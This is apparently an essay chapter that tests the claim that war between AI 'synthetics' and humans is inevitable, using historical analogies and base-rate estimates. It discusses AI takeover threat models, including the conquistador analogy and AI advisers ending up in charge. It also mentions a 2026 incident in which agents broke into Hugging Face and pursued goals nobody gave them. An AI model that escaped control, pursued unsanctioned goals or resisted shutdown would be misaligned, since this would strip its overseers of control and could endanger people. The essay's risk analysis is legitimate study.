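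The main exception to the pattern of failure was Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where about half a million slaves lived under some 30,000 whites. In August 1791 tens of thousands of slaves rose on the northern plain. They were badly armed and soon lost the plain, but nobody could defeat them in the mountains. The whites were also fighting the colony's free people of colour, and fever destroyed the 12,000 troops France sent in 1792. When France went to war with Britain and Spain the next year, Spain recruited the rebels. French officials then abolished slavery to try to keep the colony.

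The whites had earlier rejected a deal that would have conceded much less. BnF reports that the rebel leaders asked for freedom only for themselves and their families, although this so angered their followers that the deal might not have held. The settlement of 1793 didn't last either. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control and restored slavery in Guadeloupe, so the former slaves of Saint-Domingue had good reason to doubt that France would let them stay free. They fought again, won, declared independence in 1804 and killed most of the French who remained. This revolt came closer than any other slave revolt in the Americas to what the finality premise describes, but it removed the masters from one colony, and France itself survived.

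Elsewhere, slavery usually ended by law. SlaveVoyages' *Glossary* dates abolition to 1833 in the British Empire, 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil. Marques argues that most emancipation laws did not follow a slave revolt, unless one counts revolts from decades or centuries earlier. He is replying to historians such as Nelly Schmidt, who holds that a rebellion hastened every emancipation in the colonies of five European powers. Britain is a difficult case for Marques, because tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica less than two years before Parliament acted. Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom* also describes Haiti as a huge factor in Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade.

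Both Marques's view and his opponents' view weaken the argument that war is inevitable. If Marques is right, most masters lost their slaves without first losing a war to them. If his opponents are right, fear of revolt pushed governments to abolish slavery, and a risk is unlikely to stay constant when people respond by reducing it.

The war that ended slavery in the United States killed roughly 700,000 people. But free people on both sides started it and did most of the fighting, much as de Garis expects humans to fight one another over artilects. The war of extermination that Jefferson feared never followed. Black Americans suffered lynchings and were kept from voting for most of a century, and the violence came overwhelmingly from whites. Yet more than 160 years after emancipation, the two populations still share a country. Slavery created the risk of slave revolts, so the risk ended with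 emancipation.

The history of slavery may overstate how often synthetics would want to rebel and understate how often they would win. Slaves wanted freedom for the reasons any human would, whereas a synthetic might want it only if its makers gave it that desire, perhaps by accident. Slaves also couldn't copy themselves, and they nearly always faced better-armed opponents.

### Small forces against empires

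Slaves were usually too weak to win, but some small groups have won against huge odds. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, compares AI to three European commanders of the early sixteenth century who did so. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years had conquered the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and later took the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

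Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only slightly better technology and strategy, even if it knows little about its opponents and quarrels with its own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. His essay makes an AI takeover look less far-fetched, though Kokotajlo acknowledges that it doesn't prove anything about AI.

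Matthew Barnett, whose case for giving AIs freedom was discussed earlier, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed much of the native population but far fewer Spaniards. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. Barnett also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs.

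Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and argued that the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered if disease had cut their opponents' strength by 90 per cent. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90 per cent of its people can hardly organise a defence. Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeated that his overall view hadn't changed.

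The 90 per cent figure is misleading for Mexico. Many estimates do put the fall in population that high, but it took about a century. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after Cortés had first entered it, and had killed a much smaller share of the people by the time the city fell in August 1521. But the dead included the new emperor, which fits Barnett's point about organisation.

The size of the armies matters more to the comparison with AI. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault give Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The two armies may have been about the same size, and at least 98 per cent of the army usually called Spanish was native. Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) treats the conquest as a war among Mesoamericans in which the Spaniards took part without controlling events.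 Older accounts relied heavily on the letters and memoirs of the conquerors, including Cortés, who had good reason to exaggerate his own cunning. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that these writings present an exploitative project as a just war.

On this newer reading, the conquest of Mexico resembles a war in which some humans use synthetics against other humans more than a war between synthetics and all of humanity. Kokotajlo allows for this possibility. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge. Something similar happened to Cortés's allies. The Spaniards later broke treaties with them and took control of the whole region, although Tlaxcala, the most important ally, kept its own government and some privileges for most of the colonial period.

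Several such expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures and denies that he picked only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, and only four of the 300 who marched inland are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto died in 1542 after three years in what is now the south-eastern United States, having conquered nothing, and only about half of his men survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The three conquests show that such victories are possible, but not how often a small force that tries will win.

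Other meetings led to treaties. The Mapuche of southern Chile destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river after 1598, and at a parley in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier. Raids and several more wars followed, but so did regular parleys, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile and Argentina conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century. The arrangement had lasted more than two centuries and ended soon after the balance of power shifted sharply towards the two republics, which by then had railways, telegraphs and repeating rifles.

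In northern Canada, the Hudson's Bay Company traded with the Cree for two hundred years from 1670 without a general war. The company's few hundred men depended on the Cree for furs and often for food, and the Cree came to rely on the company for guns, kettles and cloth. In 1870 the company's lands passed to Canada, which wanted them for farmers and had much less use for trappers. Within fifteen years the buffalo were nearly gone, most of the Cree had signed away their land, and some of them were fighting Canadian troops. The newcomers' shift from wanting furs to wanting farmland did more harm than the differences between the two groups had done in the previous two centuries.

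These conquests are also poor evidence that defeat is final. The Aztec and Inca states disappeared, but more than a million people still speak the Aztecs' language and several million speak the Incas'. The languages survived partly because the Spaniards wanted workers, and synthetics might not want any.

### Two human species

The Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, were probably the people most different from *Homo sapiens* that our species ever met. In this comparison, our ancestors represent the synthetics because they were the newcomers, and the Neanderthals represent the organics. The Neanderthals disappeared completely, so this case seems at first to support the finality premise better than any other.

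*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates the spread of modern humans across Eurasia to around 45,000 years ago and the end of the Neanderthals to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, so the two species overlapped for 4,000 to 6,000 years, about as long as written history. The overlap may have been longer in places. A child's tooth from Mandrin cave in southern France suggests that a few *Homo sapiens* were there about 54,000 years ago. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups of Neanderthals surviving in southern Spain until about 37,000 years ago, though *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* treats the date of their extinction there as uncertain.

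Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* cites two recent estimates of when most of the Neanderthal DNA in living people entered our species: 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. Neanderthal DNA still makes up 1 to 2 per cent of the genomes of people whose ancestors come from outside Africa.

There is almost no evidence of war between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* concludes that nobody has substantiated the idea of direct confrontation. One Neanderthal from Shanidar cave in Iraq has a rib wound that might have come from a light throwing spear, a weapon some researchers associate with *Homo sapiens*, but a single wound is too little to establish that the two groups were at war. The lack of evidence is only weak evidence of peace, because so few skeletons survive.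 Small bands of hunters, though, would have struggled to organise the sustained violence that counts as war.

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction, and more than one may have contributed. Small, scattered groups may have died out through bad luck and inbreeding, the climate may have become too harsh, *Homo sapiens* may have taken the best land and food, or interbreeding may have absorbed the Neanderthals into the larger population. If newcomers made up just 1 per cent of a group's parents in each generation, the group's original ancestry would fall to about a tenth after 230 generations, or around 6,000 years.

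New DNA evidence complicated this account in 2026. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most of the last European Neanderthals to a single expansion from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. Cosimo Posth, its senior author, told Live Science in *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* that this lack of diversity may have made them less able to survive shocks, but he doesn't believe their extinction had a single cause.

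A study of 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France then found almost no mating between close relatives, even shortly before the extinction. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, Day (2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out". This is compatible with the earlier finding, since people descended from a few distant founders can still avoid mating with close relatives, but it makes it harder to blame inbreeding for the extinction in every region. According to Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic*, these Neanderthals also had no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry, although both species were then living in north-western Europe, which counts against absorption there.

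If a healthy population vanished within a few thousand years of the newcomers' arrival, competition becomes a more likely cause. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* points to the ecological principle that two species living in the same way in the same place can't coexist indefinitely. This competition need not have been violent, because a group that finds slightly less food each winter can disappear over fifty generations.

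The Neanderthals are therefore a warning about slow displacement, which the definition of war excludes. The comparison is weakest on the cause of that displacement, because Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. Synthetics would compete with organics for energy and land but not for food, and how much their needs overlapped would depend partly on choices that Neanderthals could not make.

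### Rising and ruling powers

States can be dangerous to each other without being very different. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war that began in 431 BC on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Translators often write that these made war inevitable, but his verb is closer to "forced". In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. Synthetics whose abilities were growing quickly would be a rising power, so the count is a test of whether such shifts in power are as dangerous as the theory of preventive war implies.

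Allison doesn't think war is inevitable even in these cases, and his argument draws on the four that did not lead to war. Spain overtook Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtook Britain in the early twentieth, the Soviet Union challenged the United States during the Cold War, and Germany has become the leading power in Europe since 1990.

Critics, including Steve Chan in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), have attacked both Allison's choice of cases and the way he classifies them. Even the original example is open to dispute, because the historian Donald Kagan argued that Athens's power had stopped growing in the years before the war. Several of the twelve wars also fit the pattern badly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was several times larger than Japan's and was not about to be overtaken. In 1914, German leaders seem to have feared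 Russia's growth at least as much as British leaders feared Germany's, which would make Germany the threatened power. Allison may also have misclassified some of the peaceful cases. He counts the Cold War as one, but Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea.

Allison's sixteen cases aren't independent either, since the Habsburgs appear in three of them and Germany in four. Some last several generations, long enough for a war to start for any reason. If the chance of war between two great powers were 2 per cent a year, about three quarters of pairs would fight within seventy years, even with neither power rising. To show that a shift in power adds to the danger, Allison would need to compare his cases with rivals whose relative strength was stable over similar periods, and his list contains none.

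His cases do offer some evidence about the other premises. All the defeated nations survived, and Germany and Japan later became close allies of countries that had bombed their cities to rubble. The two most recent cases are the Cold War and the rise of Germany since 1990, and neither led to war. Two cases can't establish a trend, and nuclear weapons may explain one of them, but a constant danger of war would lead us to expect the opposite.

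### Neighbours that stopped fighting

Lists of wars leave out the neighbours that never fought, or that fought for centuries and then stopped. The anthropologist Douglas Fry and eight colleagues studied such groups in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (2021). A peace system is a cluster of neighbouring societies that don't make war on each other, though they may fight outsiders. The researchers compared sixteen peace systems with thirty other societies, scoring each on features that might help keep the peace.

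The peace systems scored higher on six of the factors. Their members had more of a common identity, had more friendly contact and depended more on one another. Their values discouraged war, as did their myths and rituals, and their leaders worked for peace. In a machine-learning analysis, norms, values and rituals opposed to war best distinguished the peace systems from the rest.

That last result doesn't establish that the norms produce peace, because peace may also produce the norms. A society that has not fought its neighbours for generations will probably have norms against fighting them. The study also covers only 46 cases, so the ranking of the features could have changed if the researchers had chosen a few different cases. The study is much stronger evidence that lasting peace between separate peoples is possible and has occurred among villages as well as modern states.

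One of the best-known examples is in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where about ten peoples speak languages from several unrelated families. One people is known for pottery, another for bows and another for shell ornaments, and they trade these goods, intermarry and attend each other's ceremonies. They could presumably all learn to make pots, but leaving some crafts to their neighbours preserves a reason to stay on good terms. Synthetics and organics might do the same on purpose, but such an arrangement is fragile if one side can make everything itself more cheaply than it can buy it.

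The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, relied more on a shared institution. Five nations in what is now New York State ended their feuds by forming a league, with a council of chiefs that had to agree on common decisions. Peace among them lasted well over 150 years. They still fought others, and in 1649 they destroyed the confederacy of the Wendat, who spoke a related language and lived in much the same way. The American Revolution later divided the league. At the battle of Oriskany in 1777, Oneida warriors fought for the Americans against Mohawks and Senecas on the British side. An outside shock ended a peace that had worked well within the league, as the persistence premise would lead us to expect.

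Some former enemies have gone further and stopped preparing for war with each other. Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such a group a security community in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). Denmark and Sweden fought repeatedly for centuries but have not fought since 1814. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now have a joint brigade. Brazil and Argentina, which both had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material. This case is especially useful for thinking about synthetics because each side gave the other a way to check its promises.

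Countries can keep planning for war with each other long after they stop fighting. Britain and the United States made peace in 1815, but as late as 1930 American officers completed a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Governments also have to maintain the habit of not planning for war, and it can weaken even after it seems secure. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return as president, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally since 1949. No war followed from the remark.

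### What goes with war, and what doesn't

Three conditions recur in the violent cases: power changed hands quickly, one side had no standing in the other's law, or the two sides had no court or council that both accepted. The table compares several pairs of groups. Its entries are rough and may be biased by hindsight, since anyone filling it in already knows which pairs fought.

| Pair | Rapid power shift | One side without legal standing | Shared court or council | Result |
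|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves and masters in Saint-Domingue, 1791 | Yes | Yes | No | War |
| Former slaves and masters in the British Caribbean, after 1838 | No | Partly | Yes | Unrest, no general war |
| Spaniards and Aztecs, 1519 | Yes | Yes | No | War |
| Spaniards and Mapuche, after 1641 | No | Partly | Regular parleys | Long truces, some wars |
| France and Germany, 1870 to 1945 | Yes | No | Weak | Three wars |
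| France and Germany, since 1952 | Yes, in 1990 | No | Yes | Peace |

France and Germany are the most instructive pair because their peoples hardly changed between 1914 and 1990. They still spoke the same two languages when German unification suddenly shifted power towards Germany in 1990. By then the two countries had shared courts and councils for nearly forty years, and they stayed at peace. These institutions might not survive a larger shift in power, and they don't fully explain the peace, because both countries also had American troops on their side in the Cold War.

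Legal exclusion seems to do most harm when it is permanent. Slaves had almost no lawful way to improve their position, so revolt and escape were among their few options. The 1841 revolt on the American ship *Creole* shows how much the law could matter. *Slave Ship Rebellions* (Mareite, 2019) recounts how at least 19 of the 139 slaves on board overpowered the crew and sailed to Nassau in the Bahamas. Britain had abolished slavery there, so once ashore they no longer had anyone to fight.

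Difference by itself explains little about which groups fight each other. The Tlaxcalans spoke the same language as the Aztecs and worshipped many of the same gods, yet they joined the far more foreign Spanish to destroy them. The Haudenosaunee spared neighbours in their league but attacked very similar peoples outside it, while the peoples of the Upper Xingu keep the peace without a common language. If difference caused war, alliances and wars should follow it more closely.

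Difference can still make the other conditions worse. Slaveholders in the Americas used skin colour to decide who could be property, which made the line easy to enforce and hard to cross, even for people who had been freed. The line between organics and synthetics would be at least as easy to draw. Today's AI systems have no legal standing, and their abilities are growing fast. In the human cases, that combination was dangerous even between groups whose members could intermarry.

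However, all the groups that made lasting peace were human. Their members needed food and sleep, feared death and could recognise grief in a stranger. Synthetics may have none of these traits. The Neanderthals died out even though they probably shared them all with us.

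## How to estimate the base rate

To estimate how often to expect war, we need a base rate as well as knowledge of the conditions that tend to go with war. A base rate is how often an event happens in a class of comparable cases, before adjusting for the details of the new case. An insurer pricing a policy for a thatched cottage might start from how often houses in the county burn down, then raise the figure because of the thatch.

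A base rate comes from a reference class, which is a set of similar cases, and every case belongs to more than one class. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen who moved to Madeira were harmed by it, while nine out of ten people with consumption who moved there benefited. An Englishman with consumption couldn't decide from either figure whether to go. He would learn most from what happened to other Englishmen with consumption, but each detail added to the class leaves fewer cases to learn from. The class that exactly fits organics and synthetics contains only our own civilisation, whose record has barely begun.

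### Counting the wars that didn't happen

The base rate of war is the number of wars divided by the number of occasions when a war could have started. The number of wars is fairly easy to find because historians write about them. The number of occasions is harder to find because few people write about disputes that didn't lead to war, such as a quarrel between two neighbouring peoples over a well.

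The denominator is usually measured in dyad-years, where one dyad-year is one pair of groups observed for one year. If twenty pairs of neighbours fight five wars in fifty years, the rate is five in 1,000 dyad-years, or half a per cent a year for each pair. Someone who read only about the pairs that fought might think neighbours always fight.

In their 1996 article on ethnic cooperation, Fearon and Laitin tried to estimate the missing denominator for 36 African countries up to 1979. They divided the number of violent incidents in each year by the number that could have happened, given how many ethnic groups lived in each country. They did this twice, counting fewer groups the second time. The last column of the table shows what each rate would imply over a century if it stayed constant.

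| Type of violence | Groups counted | Incidents per potential case per year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war | More | 0.0028 | 24% |
| Civil war | Fewer | 0.023 | 90% |
| Ethnic violence | More | 0.0005 | 5% |
| Ethnic violence | Fewer | 0.0039 | 32% |

Counting fewer groups makes the same wars look about eight times as common. The better count depends on whether the smallest groups could have fought at all. A few hundred people with their own language could hardly start a civil war, so including them makes the rate look too low. Similarly, with synthetics, treating each of a million copies of a program as a separate party would make war seem extremely rare per party, even if a war between humans and all the copies were likely.

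Even the 24 per cent is too high, because it counts an incident once for every year it lasted. If the average civil war lasted four years, only a quarter of the counted incidents were new wars. The rate of new wars would then be 0.0007 a year, and the chance of one within a century about 7 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that every group is equally likely to fight, but violence tends to cluster in a few. Suppose that ten groups in a hundred face a 2.8 per cent chance of war each year and the other ninety face none. The average is still 0.28 per cent, but only about 9 per cent of the groups would have fought after a century, because most of the wars would be repeats among the same ten. A new group that didn't know which kind it was should therefore expect about a 9 per cent chance of war over a century, not 24.

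Jack Paine later found, in *Ethnic Violence in Africa* (2019), that 79 per cent of Africa's politically relevant ethnic groups took part in no ethnic civil war between 1946 and 2013. If each group had faced a constant 0.023 chance of joining one each year, about 79 per cent would have fought in that time, but only 21 per cent did. A rate of about 0.0035 a year would fit Paine's figure. He too left out many of the smallest groups, so his choice of groups can't easily explain the gap. Repeated counting and clustering probably explain much of it.

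Fearon and Laitin also made two counts for the former Soviet Union, and found violence in 3 of 30 potential cases in one and 2 of 45 in the other. These shares cover a few years, so they need to be divided by time before they can be compared with the African rates. Over five years, they would be about 2 per cent and 1 per cent a year. Both counts also include very few events. With 3 cases out of 30, the underlying chance of violence over the whole period could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent.

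### Starts, totals and trends

In a larger study, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted each war only once, when it began. They found that 127 civil wars began between 1945 and 1999, or 1.92 for every hundred country-years. By the end of the period, about one country in six had a civil war in progress, so counting countries at war instead of new wars would give a figure more than eight times as high.

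The same data can also support opposite conclusions about trends. Civil war starts rose from 19 in the 1960s to 31 in the 1990s, but the number of countries rose too. The rate per country was highest in the late 1940s, at 4.6 starts per hundred country-years, compared with 2.0 in the 1990s.

Clauset (2019) warns of a similar effect in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, when researchers divide the number of wars between states by the number of pairs of states. If the number of states grows from 50 to 200, the number of pairs grows from 1,225 to 19,900. If one new war still starts every two years, the rate per pair falls by about 94 per cent, though the world is no more peaceful. Dividing by pairs makes sense only if each new pair adds another independent chance of war, and Clauset cites considerable evidence that it doesn't.

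A rate also depends on the length of its unit. Richardson's figure for revolts on slave ships is about 1.5 per hundred voyages, and a crossing usually took around two months. Six crossings in a row, or about a year at sea, would carry about a 9 per cent chance of revolt. That is several times the rate of civil war in the average country after 1945, which was 1.92 per hundred country-years.

In their 2003 study, Fearon and Laitin found that among countries with similar incomes per head, those with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and large populations did raise the risk. Fearon and Laitin think these conditions help small bands of rebels survive against weak governments. If they are right, someone estimating the risk from synthetics should pay more attention to whether governments can find and stop a hostile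 group than to how strange its members are. However, the finding covers only differences among humans, and synthetics could differ from humans far more than humans differ from each other.

### When there has been no war

Another approach uses only the record of the case itself. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after n trials in which an event has happened s times, if every possible value of its chance seemed equally plausible at the start. The chance that it happens in the next trial is

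(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

There has been no war so far, so s is 0 and the answer depends entirely on when the count begins. It could begin almost four years ago, when ChatGPT appeared, or about seventy years ago, when artificial intelligence became a field of research at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. It could also begin in July 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face became synthetics of a limited sort.

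| Start of the count | Years without war | Chance of war next year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 99% |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 1 in 6 | 95% |
| 1956 | 70 | 1 in 72 | 58% |

No machine of 1956 could have fought anyone, so it is a mistake to count every year since then as evidence that war is unlikely. Starting the count in 2026 avoids this mistake but gives an even chance of war within a year, which hardly anyone would believe. The choice of time unit also matters when the record is short. Counting four years as forty-eight months raises the chance of war in the next twelve months from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 5.

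The rule also treats the hazard as fixed, so it assumes the persistence premise and can't support it. Laplace knew his rule was for people with no other information. He applied it to the chance of the sun rising tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies.

### Learning from near misses

A record with no disasters may still contain near misses. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so a simple count of crashes would have ranked it as the safest airliner in the world. But Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with the same two failures, a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, and then the leaking fuel caught fire and the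 fire brought the aircraft down.

Hellman applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. According to Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, he looked at three events that could have set off a crisis over Cuba. They were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. He put the rate of such events at 6 per cent a year, the chance that one leads to a major crisis at 33 per cent, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10 and 50 per cent. Multiplying the three gives

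0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002, and 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.01

or between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year.

The first number is 6 per cent a year, from three events in about fifty years. The second is one third, because one of the three events led to a major crisis. Multiplying them gives one major crisis in about fifty years, so the two numbers add less information than they seem to. Hellman later merged them into a single rate, because using fewer numbers leaves less room for error or unconscious bias. His newer count is one major crisis in 66 years.

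The third number has never been tested directly. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. Hellman recalls using a range of 1 to 50 per cent in his original paper, wider than the one Blackman reports. At 1 per cent, the yearly chance falls to about 0.02 per cent, so the final estimate varies fiftyfold depending on how people judge a single crisis.

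Hellman has a separate reason to think that even 0.1 per cent a year is too low. At a rate of one crisis in 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years. If each had only a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one did would be 79 per cent. This check is useful because it doesn't need a precise probability of war for any one crisis, but it assumes that crises will continue for a thousand years at a rate estimated from just one.

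The same method could work for synthetics. The steps might be agents acting on goals nobody gave them, agents combining against an outside target, an attack that kills people, and sustained fighting. The intrusion into Hugging Face involved the first two. Nobody has seen the last two, and errors in estimating untested steps multiply. If each of three guesses could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Splitting the path into more steps may also make the risk look misleadingly low, since each new step multiplies the estimate by another number below one.

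Estimating one chain of events can't give the total risk either. Hellman considered only crises involving Cuba and left out every other way a nuclear war might start. A war with synthetics might be as likely to start with a failed attempt to shut down a useful system as with a system's escape from a test.

### Combining several classes

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses many reference classes to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence more capable than humans would be to wipe out humanity, and what share of humanity's resources it would control. The table shows his estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years. For products, it shows the share with a serious defect, which he used as a rough substitute.

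| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Present AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Defects in cars, drugs and other products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

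Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement, giving less to the classes that seemed less informative. The method of averaging also matters. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.3 per cent. This is because the largest estimates dominate an ordinary average, while very small ones have much more influence on a geometric mean. Depending on such choices, his average chance of extinction by 2070 is between 0.03 and 4 per cent, within a full range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

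Some of the figures need caution. His geometric mean for present AI systems is 0.139 per cent, which is higher than the largest estimate that went into it. A correctly weighted mean can't exceed its largest input. He calls the work rough and doesn't recommend the results as the final word.

Estimates based on earlier inventions can depend heavily on a starting assumption. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's method that gives more initial weight to chances near 0 and 1. With no extinctions in n cases, it estimates the chance as 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). His lowest figure, 0.61 per cent, implies a list of about eighty inventions, and his highest implies about seven broad categories. Dividing the same history into the finer list therefore lowers the estimate roughly tenfold. The record would also contain no extinctions if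 the true chance were fairly high and humans had been lucky, since nobody would be left to record an extinction.

None of these figures is the chance of war, since war and extinction could each happen without the other. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of human resources that such systems would control average between 16 and 26 per cent, much higher than his estimates of the chance of extinction. Like the arguments about gradual disempowerment, these estimates suggest that losing control could be a larger danger than extermination.

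Freitas-Groff answers two objections to the method. Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his list, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Yudkowsky objected that people use such comparisons to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that the comparisons should begin a discussion rather than end it.

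### From wars to catastrophes

Another reference class is every event that has killed a large part of humanity, whatever the cause. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's people within a decade. That makes the chance of such an event about 2 per cent a year. For events that kill 10 per cent, the chance is about 0.2 per cent a year.

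Extending the pattern to events that kill everyone would give a probability of 0.02 per cent a year, but that is a large extrapolation. The pattern already fails for smaller disasters, since events that kill 0.1 per cent of humanity are less than half as common as it predicts. Only five of the seventeen disasters on Steinhardt's full list, which goes back further than 1500, were wars; eight were famines and four were epidemics. The count of disasters is also incomplete. Recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and even famines do so, although farming was improving. Steinhardt suspects that the increases reflect better record-keeping.

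He also looked at extinctions. About 34 per cent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with a normal figure of about 4 per cent, and humans were a major cause. If the arrival of humans is treated as a single event, each species faced an alarming one in three chance of extinction, but spread over 40,000 years the risk was only about 1 in 100,000 a year. Early humans spread on foot and had children slowly, so the yearly figure would be a poor guide to anything that could copy itself in minutes.

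### How long a peace has to last

A growing number of peaceful years may not mean that the hazard is falling. Large wars between states offer a test, because there have been relatively few since 1945. Clauset examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

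To see whether the small number of large wars in the postwar period could be chance, Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed. He kept the real dates on which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became convincing evidence of a lasting change. An earlier article, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), estimated 100 to 140 years.

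This does not prove that the danger of large wars has stayed the same. Statisticians at the University of Oslo say that Clauset has not yet rejected the hypothesis of no change. A real decline might not show up in so few events. Clauset told Nautilus that a model including who fought, where and why might need less time to detect one. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a somewhat shorter figure for the very largest wars. He told Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that the world would have to go another 70 to 75 years without a war on the scale of the two world wars before people could be confident that the rate of such wars had changed.

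The requirement for synthetics would be at least as demanding. If the hazard of war were a constant 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of 298 years without war. Ruling out that hazard with the usual 95 per cent confidence would therefore take about three centuries of peace, and ruling out a hazard of 0.1 per cent would take about three thousand years. Even then, the record would show only that the hazard had been low, not that it would keep falling.

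*Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* provides some evidence on how the danger changes within a single pair of states. It finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, with most gaps short and a few extremely long. Under this pattern, the chance of a new conflict is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the last one, so after fifty quiet years it is a fifth of what it was after ten. This is the same slow decline as the hazard of 1 per cent divided by the number of the year, under which war is certain eventually but may take an extremely long time to come.

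That result would favour the persistence premise if it applied forever. But a gap runs from one conflict to the next, so pairs that fought once and never again contribute no complete gaps, and those pairs are the most likely to have found a permanent peace. The data also cover only two centuries, so they can't show what happens to the hazard after that.

### Whether synthetics are too new for any class

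A strong objection to all these comparisons is that synthetics would be unlike anything in history. African ethnic groups, nuclear powers and mammals are all biological or run by biological beings, and none of them can copy itself from one computer to another. The true rate could lie outside the range of every class on the list, just as the Concorde's risk lay outside the range for ordinary airliners.

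If synthetic intelligences are too new for base rates, they are also too new for the claims that created beings always turn on their creators or that stronger groups always destroy weaker ones. Those claims rely on reference classes too, and people who make them usually don't count the exceptions. Without them, the argument for inevitability rests only on the theory of conflict, which has not supplied a rate by itself.

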